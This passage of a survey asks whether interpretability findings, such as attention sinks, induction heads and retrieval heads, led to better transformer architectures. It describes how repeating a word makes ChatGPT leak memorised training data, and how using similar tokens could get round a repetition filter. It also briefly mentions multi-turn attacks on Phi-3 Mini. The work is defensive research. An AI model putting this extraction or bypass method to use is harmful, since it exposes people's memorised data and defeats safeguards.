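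OpenAI used a version of the extra term in gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Each attention head learns its own value of s. In the model card, OpenAI likens the term to off-by-one softmax and attention sinks, so this redesign does seem to come from the finding. It is less clear how much the term helps. The experiment by Xiao and colleagues doesn't test it directly, because their extra term was fixed and their sink token had its own key and value.

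### Spare tokens for image models

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) started from a problem with DINOv2, an image model from Meta. LOST, a method that finds objects using a model's internal features, worked badly with DINOv2, although it had worked well with the earlier DINO.

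Darcet and colleagues found that about 2% of DINOv2's output tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest, mostly in plain background areas. These outliers had lost much of their local information. A linear probe identified an ordinary token's position in the image 41.7% of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8% of the time. Yet a classifier given a single outlier token identified the type of aircraft in a picture 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary token. They concluded that the model reuses patches that merely repeat their neighbours to store information about the whole image, which would mean that these sinks do more than absorb unused attention.

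The fix was to add a few learnable tokens, called registers, to the input and discard them at the output. The outliers disappeared from the image patches and, as with StyleGAN2's droplets, the redesign preserved their function without the damage. On one standard dataset, LOST's score rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 with DeiT-III. With OpenCLIP it fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1, even though the outliers disappeared there too. Researchers had already used similar memory tokens for translation in 2020, and the diagnosis gave a reason to use them in image models.

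Whether a token counts as an outlier depends on the cutoff. Darcet and colleagues set theirs by hand where DINOv2's vector lengths split into two groups. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the 2% of tokens with the longest vectors in each model, so it will find outliers even in a model that has no separate group of long vectors.

Adding registers requires retraining the model. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, avoided this by finding the neurons that create the outliers. In one OpenCLIP model, fewer than ten neurons in a single layer were consistently very active on outlier patches. They add one blank token to the input of an already trained model. For each of these "register neurons", they copy the neuron's highest activation to the blank token and set its activation on every other token to zero, which moves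 the outliers from the image patches to the blank token.

| DINOv2, large version | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation score | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 86.3 | 48.2 | 0.387 |
| Trained registers | 86.7 | 49.1 | 0.382 |
| Register added afterwards | 86.3 | 49.1 | 0.378 |

Intervening on random neurons had little effect on where the outliers appeared. Switching off the register neurons lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs the outliers somewhere. This is one of the clearest cases in which knowing what a component is for changed the repair, because an engineer who treated the outliers as a defect and removed them would have made the model much worse.

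### Outliers in 8-bit arithmetic

Developers often quantise a finished model, which means storing and computing with its numbers at low precision to save memory and time. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values. If those values must cover 0 to 735, they are about 2.9 apart, and an activation of 1 rounds to 0. A single massive activation can therefore erase much of the information in the others. A smaller range would preserve the ordinary values but cut off the large ones, which the model also needs.

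The figure of 735 comes from experiments on BERT, an older Google language model, in *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023). More than 97% of BERT's outliers occurred at separator markers, full stops and commas. A head connected to the coordinate with the most outliers gave almost all its attention to these same uninformative tokens, whose value vectors were small. Bondarenko and colleagues concluded that training had pushed some heads towards leaving the residual stream unchanged, and that the outliers were a side effect of the extreme scores this required.

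They designed two ways to let a head do nothing without extreme scores. Clipped softmax stretches the weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1. In its simplest successful form:

new weight = clip(1.03 × weight − 0.03, 0, 1)

Any weight below about 2.9% becomes exactly zero. In the four-token example, a score of 4 for the first token is now enough to bring the other weights, at 1.7% each, to zero. Clipped weights also pass back no gradient, so training no longer pushes the gap wider.

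The second method, gated attention, multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that a tiny network computes from the layer's input. Both methods went into models trained from scratch, which Bondarenko and colleagues then converted to 8 bits:

| Full precision → 8-bit | Ordinary attention | Clipped softmax | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, perplexity | 4.49 → 1,294 | 4.39 → 4.52 | 4.45 → 4.65 |
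| OPT 125M, perplexity | 15.84 → 21.18 | 16.29 → 37.20 | 15.55 → 16.02 |
| OPT 1.3B, perplexity | 12.13 → 989.6 | – | 12.21 → 29.95 |
| Small vision transformer, accuracy (%) | 80.75 → 69.24 | 80.89 → 79.77 | 81.01 → 79.82 |

The improvement in BERT is large, and the fix follows closely from the diagnosis. But clipped softmax made quantisation worse in OPT, Meta's family of left-to-right language models, and Bondarenko and colleagues couldn't explain why. The gate helped in every model tested, though the larger OPT model still performed much worse after quantisation. For an existing model, a developer may prefer the usual remedy of keeping the outliers at higher precision, which slows the model somewhat but avoids retraining.

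### Repeating a word a thousand times

In 2023 researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word over and over could make it start producing unrelated text, including memorised training data. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this failure to the same mechanism that creates attention sinks.

In LLaMA-2, heads in the first attention layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, which marks it as the first. If a prompt repeats the word "poem" a thousand times, nearly every token the last "poem" can attend to is another "poem". Averaging identical values gives the same value whatever the weights, so the layer's output is almost what it would be for a single "poem" at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues prove that the two outputs become indistinguishable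 as the number of repetitions grows.

A "sink neuron" in the next layer then responds to the repeated words as it does to a first token, giving them massive activations. This took about 450 repetitions in LLaMA-1, about 1,000 in LLaMA-2 and about 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. Switching off the sink neurons in these models removed the large activations from both the repeated words and the true first token.

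The patch records the neuron's activation at the second token and uses that value at every later position, so the first token remains a sink and no later token can become one. Leaving the neuron off would also remove the sink that the model normally relies on.

The patch's side effects were small but perhaps not zero. LLaMA-2's scores on five benchmarks changed by less than a point, mostly upwards, while Mistral's fell on all five, by 0.48 to 1.11 points. The evidence that the patch works is weaker, because Yona and colleagues show examples of corrected outputs but don't measure how often the patched model repeats words correctly or whether it leaks less training data.

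A simpler defence would be to reject prompts with long repetitions, but Yona and colleagues argue that an attacker could get around this. Some heads in LLaMA-2's first layer handle whole groups of tokens, so two different tokens from the same group, such as "Sch" and "Com", can also trigger the sink neuron. A filter for repeated words would miss them. Few people would have found this weakness by testing prompts. Yona and colleagues didn't measure how often it leads to a successful attack.

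### A gate on the attention output

The redesign with the strongest evidence came from Alibaba's Qwen team in May 2025. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants of attention in models with 15 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. The best one multiplies the output Y of each attention head by a gate:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

X is the layer's input, W is a learned matrix, σ maps each number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two sides coordinate by coordinate. A head can now output almost nothing by setting its gate values close to 0, even though its attention weights still add up to 1. In the 15-billion-parameter model, average attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer it fell from 83% to 4%.

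| Change to the 15B model | Added parameters (millions) | Perplexity | MMLU (%) | Attention on first token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.79 | 46.7 |
| More query heads | 201 | 5.953 | 58.45 | – |
| Four more experts | 400 | 5.964 | 58.84 | – |
| Output gate, one number per coordinate | 201 | 5.761 | 60.82 | 4.8 |
| Output gate, one number per head | 1.6 | 5.792 | 60.05 | 7.3 |
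| Output gate, shared by all heads | 201 | 5.801 | 60.06 | 30.1 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 25 | 5.820 | 59.17 | 29.7 |
| Output gate that can't go below 0.5 | 201 | 5.900 | 60.05 | 45.1 |

The baselines control unusually well for the parameters the gate adds. Extra heads or experts with at least as many added parameters helped much less than the gate, and a gate with only 1.6 million parameters gave most of the benefit.

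However, the table also suggests that removing sinks isn't the main reason for the lower perplexity. The gate that can't go below 0.5 leaves the sink almost untouched, yet it gives nearly half of the full improvement. The gate on the value vectors gives more than three quarters of the improvement and leaves 29.7% of attention on the first token. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the nonlinearity the gate adds. In ordinary attention, two matrices follow each other with nothing nonlinear between them, so together they can do no more than one matrix of limited rank. A gate between them removes that limit. Normalising each head's output at the same point, which adds almost no parameters, also lowered perplexity, to 5.847.

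The gate also made training more stable. When Qiu and colleagues doubled the learning rate of a 48-layer model, perplexity rose from 7.421 to 9.195 with ordinary attention but only from 7.288 to 7.325 with the gate. In a longer run at the higher rate, the ordinary model failed to train. Adding a normalisation step, a simpler change, also restored stability in the shorter run, but perplexity was 7.407, barely better than the ordinary model's 7.421 at the lower rate.

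The gated version did much better than ordinary attention on texts longer than those the models had trained on. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the two designs were about equal at 32,000 tokens, with 79.50 for ordinary attention and 79.77 for the gated version. Qiu and colleagues then extended both models to 128,000 tokens by a standard adjustment to how they encode position, and the ordinary model scored 31.65 and the gated one 58.82. The sink therefore did no visible harm at lengths the models had trained on, but Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that it may make a model less able to adapt to changes in its position encoding. They have no theory of why this happens.

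### Did the finding lead to the gate?

The gate may be the most important change associated with research on attention sinks, but work on the 2025 version didn't start with sinks. Several recent architectures had combined gates with other changes, and Qiu and colleagues wanted to find out what the gates contributed, which nobody had worked out. One design used a gate to choose between several attention "experts", and it kept much of its advantage even with a single expert, when the gate had nothing to choose between. That result prompted the broad comparison. The sink analysis came afterwards, to explain why the best variant worked, so it fails the first test for a useful finding, which is that it came before the fix.

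In 2023, Bondarenko and colleagues diagnosed attention heads that needed a way to do nothing, and built a gate almost the same as the one Qiu and colleagues later used. Qiu and colleagues name *Quantizable Transformers*, the 2023 paper, as the work closest to their own. Bondarenko and colleagues designed their gate for quantisation, tested it on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and were cautious about its small gains at full precision. Their diagnosis led them to the right component two years early, but only an expensive comparison on much larger models showed that it was worth having for other reasons. Those later results probably did more than the diagnosis to persuade developers.

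Bondarenko and colleagues explained attention sinks and largely removed the resulting outliers in June 2023, before sinks had their present name. Their work complicates the timeline in the survey by Su and colleagues, in which researchers first exploited sinks (from 2023), then explained them (from 2024) and then removed them (from 2025).

Production models have adopted the gate. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses it. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports the same of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of one million tokens. Only 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use gated attention of this general type. The other 69 use a mechanism that needs less computation and whose memory doesn't grow with the text.

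Researchers are still working out how the gate works. Kim and colleagues tested whether it simply shrinks everything a head produces by the same amount. In a gated model with about a billion parameters, they measured how much of the variation between tokens remained after the gate, correcting for overall size. Along directions closely tied to sinks, 74.0% remained, compared with 94.5% along other directions. When they replaced each gate vector with its average, the difference mostly disappeared. The gate therefore seems to weaken sinks selectively, which helps explain a design that was already in use.

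### Sinks without massive activations

Bondarenko and colleagues treated the outliers as a consequence of attention heads learning to do nothing. If that fully explained the outliers, removing either them or this behavior would always remove the other. Sun and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. Their sink ratio measures how common sinks are among a model's heads.

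| Change to the 7B model | Perplexity | Sink ratio (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7 | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function | 10.0 | 61.0 | 153 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0 | 38,470 |
| Gate that depends on the current activations | 10.0 | 4.5 | 202 |
| Gate with fixed values | 10.1 | 42.2 | 1,922 |

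Massive activations and attention sinks can each be reduced without reducing the other. Changing the normalisation removes most of the massive activations but keeps the sinks, while training only on later positions reduces the sinks and makes the activations ten times as large. A developer who cares only about quantisation can therefore reduce the activations without changing the sinks.

The last two rows support the idea that a sink is a makeshift gate. The sinks nearly disappear when the model gets a gate that responds to the text, but a gate with a fixed setting can't replace them. Sun and colleagues also found more sinks in models with well-chosen training settings, so a strong sink isn't a sign that training went badly. Perplexity hardly changed in any row, whereas Qiu and colleagues reported a much larger benefit from gating.

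Rizwan and colleagues tried to find out in September 2026 whether the redesigns still work at a million tokens. They began with models of about one million parameters, small enough to train on a laptop. In an experiment on where sinks come from, a model that had to predict every token put 31.6% of its attention on the first one, while an identical model that had to predict only the final answer put 4.9% there. Both found the right answer about a third of the time. Sinks seem to form mostly because the model has to produce an output even at positions where the text contains little information to base it on.

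The test of the gate was inconclusive. Attention to the first token averaged 31.6% without the gate and 26.1% with it, but the three ungated runs ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%. The gates had also barely learned to close, averaging 0.686 after 1,500 training steps, compared with 0.116 in the large model that Qiu and colleagues trained. Tests on small models trained this briefly can't show whether the gate works in Kimi K3. Its developers reported benchmark scores at a million tokens but didn't report measurements of its sinks, and the published measurements for gated attention stop at 128,000 tokens.

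## Did findings about copying, retrieval and word position lead to better architectures?

Research on attention sinks explained the gate on attention outputs only after it had been designed. Studies of how models copy repeated text, retrieve facts from long documents and track word position seem more likely to have led to new designs, because most of them appeared before the designs that cite them, though it is less clear how much the designers took from them.

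### How a model continues a repeated sequence

If a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, a language model tends to predict B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain this by pairs of attention heads in different layers. On the sequence A B C A, a pair works like this:

1. In the earlier layer, a head at each position attends to the previous token and copies information about it into the residual stream. B's position now also carries the information that A came before.
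2. In the later layer, a second head at the final A looks for a position that had A before it. Its query matches the key at B.
3. This second head, the induction head, copies B to the final position and raises its logit.

The pair needs two layers because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first A can't carry any information about B. The head has to attend to B directly, but B's vector contains no information about A until an earlier layer adds it.

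Induction heads appear suddenly, after a model has trained on roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same period, models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues measured this as the drop in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token, which grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. But models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

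One-layer models showed neither change. To test whether missing induction heads were the reason, Olsson and colleagues let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

new k(j) = s · k(j) + (1 − s) · k(j−1)

Each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. Suppose the keys of A, B and C are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the query from the final A is (1, 0, 0). With ordinary keys, B scores 0 and the head attends to A. If s is 0.2, B's key becomes (0.8, 0.2, 0) and scores 0.8, while each A scores 0.2. The head now attends most to B without help from an earlier layer.

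With these "smeared" keys, one-layer models did learn to use earlier text, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. This is good evidence that induction heads drive the improvement in small models. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had mostly correlational evidence. They weren't trying to build a better architecture, but several later designs include something very close to their smeared key.

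### A recall test that was too easy

Attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. State space models avoid this by compressing earlier text into a memory of fixed size, but in 2022 they were clearly worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two artificial tasks to investigate why, citing the argument by Olsson and colleagues that such tasks account for most learning from context. In one, the model must output the token that followed a special marker. In the other, associative recall, the model is given several pairs of tokens and must output the partner of one token.

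Existing state space models did badly on tasks that require recalling which token followed an earlier one, so Fu and colleagues built a layer called H3 for these tasks. One part of H3 stores the last few tokens, which lets the layer detect that B came right after A and save B in a longer-lasting memory. When A appears again, the layer uses a multiplication to retrieve B.

| | S4D | Gated State Spaces | H3 | Attention |
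|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker task, accuracy (%) | 35.6 | 6.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Associative recall, accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 78.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Web text, perplexity | 24.9 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 20.6 |
| Web text, with two attention layers added, perplexity | – | 19.8 | 19.6 | – |

The perplexities are for models with about 125 million parameters. Here the finding about induction heads came first, and H3's design follows from it. But H3 looks less important in the last row, where the models have two ordinary attention layers and its lead over the older design shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.2.

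A year later, in *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), including two of H3's inventors, found that the near-perfect scores had been misleading. They picked out tokens that complete a pair of words seen earlier in the same text, excluding pairs common in training. These tokens made up 6.4% of the total but accounted for 82% of the average gap between attention and the alternatives. With about 360 million parameters, H3 had a perplexity of 4.81 on these tokens, compared with 1.98 for attention. On the same kind of token, a 70-million-parameter transformer beat a 1.4-billion-parameter Hyena model.

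Each sequence in the artificial tasks had one question, always in the same place, and the vocabulary had fewer than 50 tokens. Ordinary text requires many lookups at varying distances, with a vocabulary of thousands. H3 and Hyena mix tokens with filters that stay fixed after training, so they can't easily adapt to a new distance. Arora and colleagues wrote a harder test with many questions per sequence. They also built hybrids that apply attention selectively, depending on the input, and these closed up to 97.4% of the gap. Most of this progress came from sorting the models' errors by type of token, which doesn't require looking inside a model.

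H3's short memory lasted in a simpler form, as a short convolution, which is a weighted sum over the current token and a few earlier ones. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, traces the short convolutions in newer recurrent designs such as Mamba and Gated DeltaNet back to H3. Large open models now use these designs alongside attention, with Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3-Next and Mamba2 in Falcon-H1. A documented path therefore leads from induction heads to models in use. But knowledge of induction heads wasn't strictly necessary to arrive at short convolutions. Primer, a transformer that Google researchers found by automated search in 2021, already applied one to queries, keys and values.

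### Building the shift into a transformer

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, set out to change the transformer so that it learns induction more easily. Each head mixes neighbouring keys and, separately, neighbouring values:

new k(j) = α₁ · k(j) + α₂ · k(j−1)

new v(j) = β₁ · v(j) + β₂ · v(j−1)

If α₁ = 0, α₂ = 1, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0, a head that searches for A finds the position of B, the token after A, and reads B. The first line is almost the smeared key from 2022, except that the coefficients can take any value. On random sequences with repeats, one layer of this attention learned induction faster than two ordinary layers. Four ordinary layers learned it no faster than two.

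Canon layers, which Allen-Zhu proposed in 2025, mix neighbours more widely. They take a weighted sum over four tokens and add it to the original vector:

new h(t) = h(t) + w₀ ⊙ h(t) + w₁ ⊙ h(t−1) + w₂ ⊙ h(t−2) + w₃ ⊙ h(t−3)

The full version does this at four points in each layer: before attention; on the queries, keys and values; before the MLP; and inside the MLP. Allen-Zhu also opens with the induction argument, and compares using a whole attention layer to look at the previous token to shooting a bird with a cannon. In the follow-up, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026), 16 of the 64 training runs compare transformers with and without these layers.

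| Change to a transformer | Model size and training tokens | MMLU (%), before → after | Benchmark average (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV shifting | 2.9B, 500 billion | 37.26 → 40.88 | 36.45 → 38.57 |
| KV shifting | 19B, 200 billion | 42.68 → 43.29 | 38.06 → 38.83 |
| Canon layers | 1.3B, 1 trillion | 44.5 → 47.0 | 57.7 → 58.9 |
| Canon layers | 3B, 1 trillion | 53.2 → 56.1 | 62.3 → 63.8 |
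| Canon layers | 8B, 1 trillion | 60.6 → 62.4 | 66.9 → 67.7 |

The averages cover eight benchmarks for KV shifting and 13 for Canon layers, so they aren't comparable between the two designs.

The KV shifting results come from single runs on private data, and the ordinary 2.9B model's average score rose by 2.4 points over the last 80 billion tokens, so KV shifting's final lead of 2.1 points is not very secure. But in a smaller model, KV shifting had the lower training loss with all five random seeds.

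The evidence for Canon layers is stronger. Allen-Zhu tuned the learning rate of every model, and the worst Canon run beat the best ordinary run on the benchmark average in every setting. Because MMLU scores vary by 2 to 3 points between checkpoints, Allen-Zhu also compared whole training curves. The 8B Canon model reached the ordinary model's final MMLU score with about 28% fewer tokens. The layers add less than 0.2% to the parameters and lengthen each training step by 2.1% to 3.3%. But the Canon models also use a reduced form of position encoding, and Allen-Zhu didn't test the two changes separately in the large runs.

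### Is induction the reason these designs work?

In the trained 2.9B model with KV shifting, only 17 of 128 heads had the induction pattern, which puts more weight on the previous token's key and the current token's value. Random starting values should have put about 32 heads in that group, so training apparently moved heads out of it. Most heads ended up favouring the same token for both key and value. This is odd for a design meant to encourage induction heads. It doesn't refute the explanation that KV shifting works by making induction easier, though, because a model may need only a few such heads.

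The case is clearer for Canon layers, because Allen-Zhu tested the explanation that they help by saving an attention layer and largely rejected it. In one artificial task, a small transformer has to follow a chain of links through a list and give only the final item. The ordinary version almost always failed on four-link chains, while the Canon version got more than half of the eight-link chains right. Saving one attention layer can't explain a gain that large. In some runs, Canon layers helped only with longer chains and made no difference to one-link questions, which are the closest to induction. Putting them in the first block alone gave only a small fraction of the benefit. In these tests, versions that mixed neighbouring tokens only outside attention clearly beat the older practice of mixing them only inside it.

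Allen-Zhu's own explanation is that Canon layers speed up learning. In this account, a model learns long chains by building on short ones, and a direct connection between neighbouring tokens lets the training signal reach and correct earlier positions sooner. Allen-Zhu traces the idea partly to earlier experiments on artificial grammars, where replacing attention with a plain average of recent tokens worked surprisingly well. The induction argument is a good introduction to Canon layers, but the design came at least as much from experiments with small models on artificial tasks.

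Those small experiments predicted some results at scale but not others. They correctly predicted that Canon layers would help transformers, which became clear only in larger tests. A test of models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, hadn't clearly shown the benefit, since random seeds alone could move scores by 2 to 4 points.

The small experiments also predicted that gated linear attention, one of the simplest recurrent designs, would match Gated DeltaNet when Canon layers were added. At 8 billion parameters, the two designs' benchmark averages were within 0.3 points, though Gated DeltaNet led by one point on MMLU. Much of Gated DeltaNet's extra machinery may therefore just help it use information from neighbouring tokens, and a developer can get most of that benefit from a simpler component.

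The most striking result, the large gain in reasoning depth, has so far appeared only in models trained on the artificial task. Allen-Zhu told the large models when three people were born and which of them shared a birth year with each of three others, then asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing would get 33.3%. The 8B transformers got about 50%, and all the other models stayed within five points of guessing. Allen-Zhu attributes the low scores to a lack of such reasoning in the training data, which is plausible.

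Since the first Canon paper, two much larger open models have added short convolutions. According to Allen-Zhu, the 975-billion-parameter Inkling applies them to keys and values, and the 535-billion-parameter Marin applies them to keys. Both models also apply them to the outputs of attention and the MLP. Marin's convolution on keys closely resembles the smeared key that Olsson and colleagues tested in one-layer models. The timing alone doesn't show that either team got the idea from Canon layers, let alone from induction heads.

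### Heads that fetch facts from long texts

Induction heads also gave Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, the idea of looking for heads that fetch information from long documents. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answers. A head counts as copying a token if its strongest attention falls on a needle token at the moment the model outputs that same token. Its score is:

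retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied / all tokens in the needle

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Only 3% to 6% of heads averaged above 0.1 across about 600 tests per model. Masking the top 50 heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50, while masking random heads did much less damage. Masking the top heads also hurt step-by-step reasoning and answers to questions about news articles, but hardly affected direct answers from the model's own knowledge.

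The practical use of these findings is to save memory. A model stores keys and values for every token it has read, which takes 137 GB for Llama-3-8B at a million tokens. Keeping only those for the attention sinks and recent tokens saves most of that memory, but the model then can't use anything in between. *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) keeps all the keys and values for some heads and only those for the sinks and recent tokens for the rest. Guangxuan Xiao and Yao Fu worked on both this paper and the earlier retrieval-head study, which had suggested this application.

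DuoAttention chooses the heads by a short optimisation. Each head that stores keys and values gets a number α, which starts at 1 and mixes two kinds of attention:

output = α · (full attention) + (1 − α) · (sinks and recent tokens only)

Training on long texts with ten hidden passkeys adjusts only the α's and leaves the model's weights frozen. It penalizes differences between the model's final activations and those of the original, and a second penalty pushes every α towards zero. Heads whose α stays high keep their full memory. Training takes 2,000 steps, or a few hours on eight GPUs.

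| Largest savings from DuoAttention | Llama-2-7B type (separate keys and values for every head) | Llama-3-8B type (groups of heads share them) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with full memory in the needle test | 25% | 50% |
| Total memory | 2.55 times less | 1.67 times less |
| Speed when writing | 2.18 times faster | 1.50 times faster |
| Speed when reading the prompt | 1.73 times faster | 1.63 times faster |

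Accuracy on the needle test stayed comparable to that of full attention. Combined with low-precision storage, the method let Llama-3-8B handle 3.3 million tokens on one GPU, 6.4 times as many as the standard setup.

The 25% and 50% are much higher than the 3% to 6% of heads that Wu and colleagues identified. Part of the difference comes from heads sharing keys and values. Llama-3-8B's heads share them in groups of four, so one retrieval head makes its whole group need full memory. If 5% of heads were retrieval heads, scattered at random, about 19% of groups would contain at least one. That is still well short of 50%, and heads in models of the Llama-2 type don't share keys and values. Xiao and colleagues argue that attention scores miss some important heads because the scores don't reflect what a head copies or how much the output depends on it. They therefore define a retrieval head by how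 much the output changes when the head loses access to the middle of the text.

The discovery of retrieval heads gave good reason to expect that a fixed minority of heads would need long memory. But it didn't supply the list of heads, and its retrieval score would have been a poor way to choose them. The list came from an optimisation modelled directly on a method for pruning filters in image networks, and an engineer could have run it without knowing about retrieval heads. Still, I expect fewer people would have tried it without evidence that heads specialise in this way.

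Needle tests may also be too easy, much like the early recall tests. Allen-Zhu found that recurrent models could score close to 100% on them yet fail to recall ordinary facts. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text around five people's birth years, the best 8B recurrent model recalled the right year 68.2% of the time, while the 8B transformers stayed above 97%. Unlike a birth year, a needle such as a "magic number" stands out from the text around it. DuoAttention keeps full attention in the heads it identifies as important, so it may not share the recurrent models' weakness. Its results on LongBench, a set of more varied tasks, are better evidence. It kept more accuracy on those tasks than rival methods did with the same amount of memory.

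DuoAttention changes how software runs an existing model, not how developers design one. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) instead aims to optimise the heads themselves for long texts, using essentially the same retrieval score to choose which ones.

### Fast and slow rotations

Attention by itself doesn't depend on the order of earlier tokens, so most language models add information about position. The usual method, rotary position encoding (RoPE), splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When a head compares a query with a key, only the difference between their angles matters, so the score depends on the distance between the two tokens.

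The pairs rotate at different speeds. If a pair would match perfectly without rotation, its contribution to the score is proportional to:

cos(speed × distance)

At a speed of 1 radian per token, this cosine is 0.54 for the previous token and −0.99 for a token three places back, so the pair distinguishes sharply between nearby tokens. At 0.0001 radians per token, the cosine is still 0.995 at a distance of 1,000 tokens, so a slow pair can compare what two tokens mean almost regardless of where they are. But at 10,000 tokens, it too falls to 0.54.

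*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), a Google DeepMind study, argues that RoPE's commonly assumed benefit, making attention fade with distance, is unlikely to be the main reason it helps. In Gemma 7B, the study found that heads use the fastest rotations to attend to particular positions, as the first step of induction requires. Overall, the model relies most heavily on the slowest rotations, which the researchers suspect carry meaning. They proposed p-RoPE, which leaves the slowest pairs of dimensions unrotated, and report that it improves performance.

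The analysis came before p-RoPE, and the fix follows from it. If slow pairs carry meaning, even a small rotation will eventually disturb them in a long text. But rotating only part of each vector was already established practice. GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, rotated a quarter of each head's coordinates. The analysis gives a reason for doing this and identifies which pairs to leave unrotated. So if a newer model rotates only part of its vectors, that alone isn't evidence that its designers used the analysis.

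Allen-Zhu reached a similar design by trying different settings. In the artificial tasks, Canon layers worked better with a quarter of the coordinates rotated than with all or none. This fits the DeepMind account, because a model that gets information about neighbouring tokens from Canon layers has less need of fast rotations. The large Canon models use this setting too. On texts of about 5,000 tokens, longer than any they had trained on, they recalled a birth year between 26.7% and 70.2% of the time, compared with at most 2.6% for the ordinary transformers. Reduced rotation may well account for a large part of that gain, but the models differ in both rotation and Canon layers, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

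### Do circuits found in small models exist in larger ones?

Designing architectures around these findings requires that mechanisms found in small models also exist in large ones. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested this in the Pythia models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training. In models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they looked for the circuits behind four simple tasks, including naming Mary as the person John gives the milk to.

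Induction heads appeared after about 2 billion training tokens in most of the models, and the heads that copy the right name appeared after 2 to 8 billion. Individual heads sometimes lost their role later in training and others took over, but the overall procedure stayed the same. The procedure was also similar across model sizes, although larger models used more components. These findings support designing around a procedure, such as looking up what followed a token the last time it appeared, rather than around particular heads. An engineer who keeps a list of such heads should check it again after further training.

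The tasks were simple enough for nearly all the models to learn equally well, so these are favourable cases. Even here, heads that suppress repeated words hindered GPT-2 small by suppressing the right name, but helped in another model family, Pythia, by suppressing the wrong one. Findings in GPT-2 small about the heads that determine whether a model repeats a false statement or recalls a fact also proved a poor guide to Llama 3.1 8B.

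Even a mechanism that exists at every size may matter less to a large model, which has enough layers and training data to learn it anyway, but this could depend on the length of the text. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) prove for a simplified transformer that the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context makes it take about four times as long. If the same holds in full-sized models, a built-in link to the previous token should save more training on long texts than on short ones. Developers could test this by training models with and without the link at several context lengths.

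## How often do simpler methods do as well?

Several methods in the earlier sections looked much less useful once researchers compared them with simpler ones. A safety prompt protected Phi-3 Mini from multi-turn attacks slightly better than using a refusal feature did, and an AI judge identified bad financial advice more reliably than a method based on activations. The largest set of such comparisons comes from early 2025, when three research groups tested sparse autoencoders, then one of the field's most popular tools.

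### Detecting a known concept

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether probes work better when they use sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Their probes used only the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, whereas an ordinary probe uses every coordinate of an activation. If features match the concepts a model uses, an SAE probe should need fewer examples and be less affected by misleading data.

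Researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and ran them on Gemma-2-9B. They then simulated an engineer who tries several kinds of probe and keeps whichever does best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, this engineer chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no overall benefit when examples were scarce, one class was rare, or some labels were wrong.

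They usually did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature, with the automatic label "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase in English with an AUROC of 0.99. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) After translation into French, the score fell to 0.64. The feature responded to the English words, a limit missing from its label.

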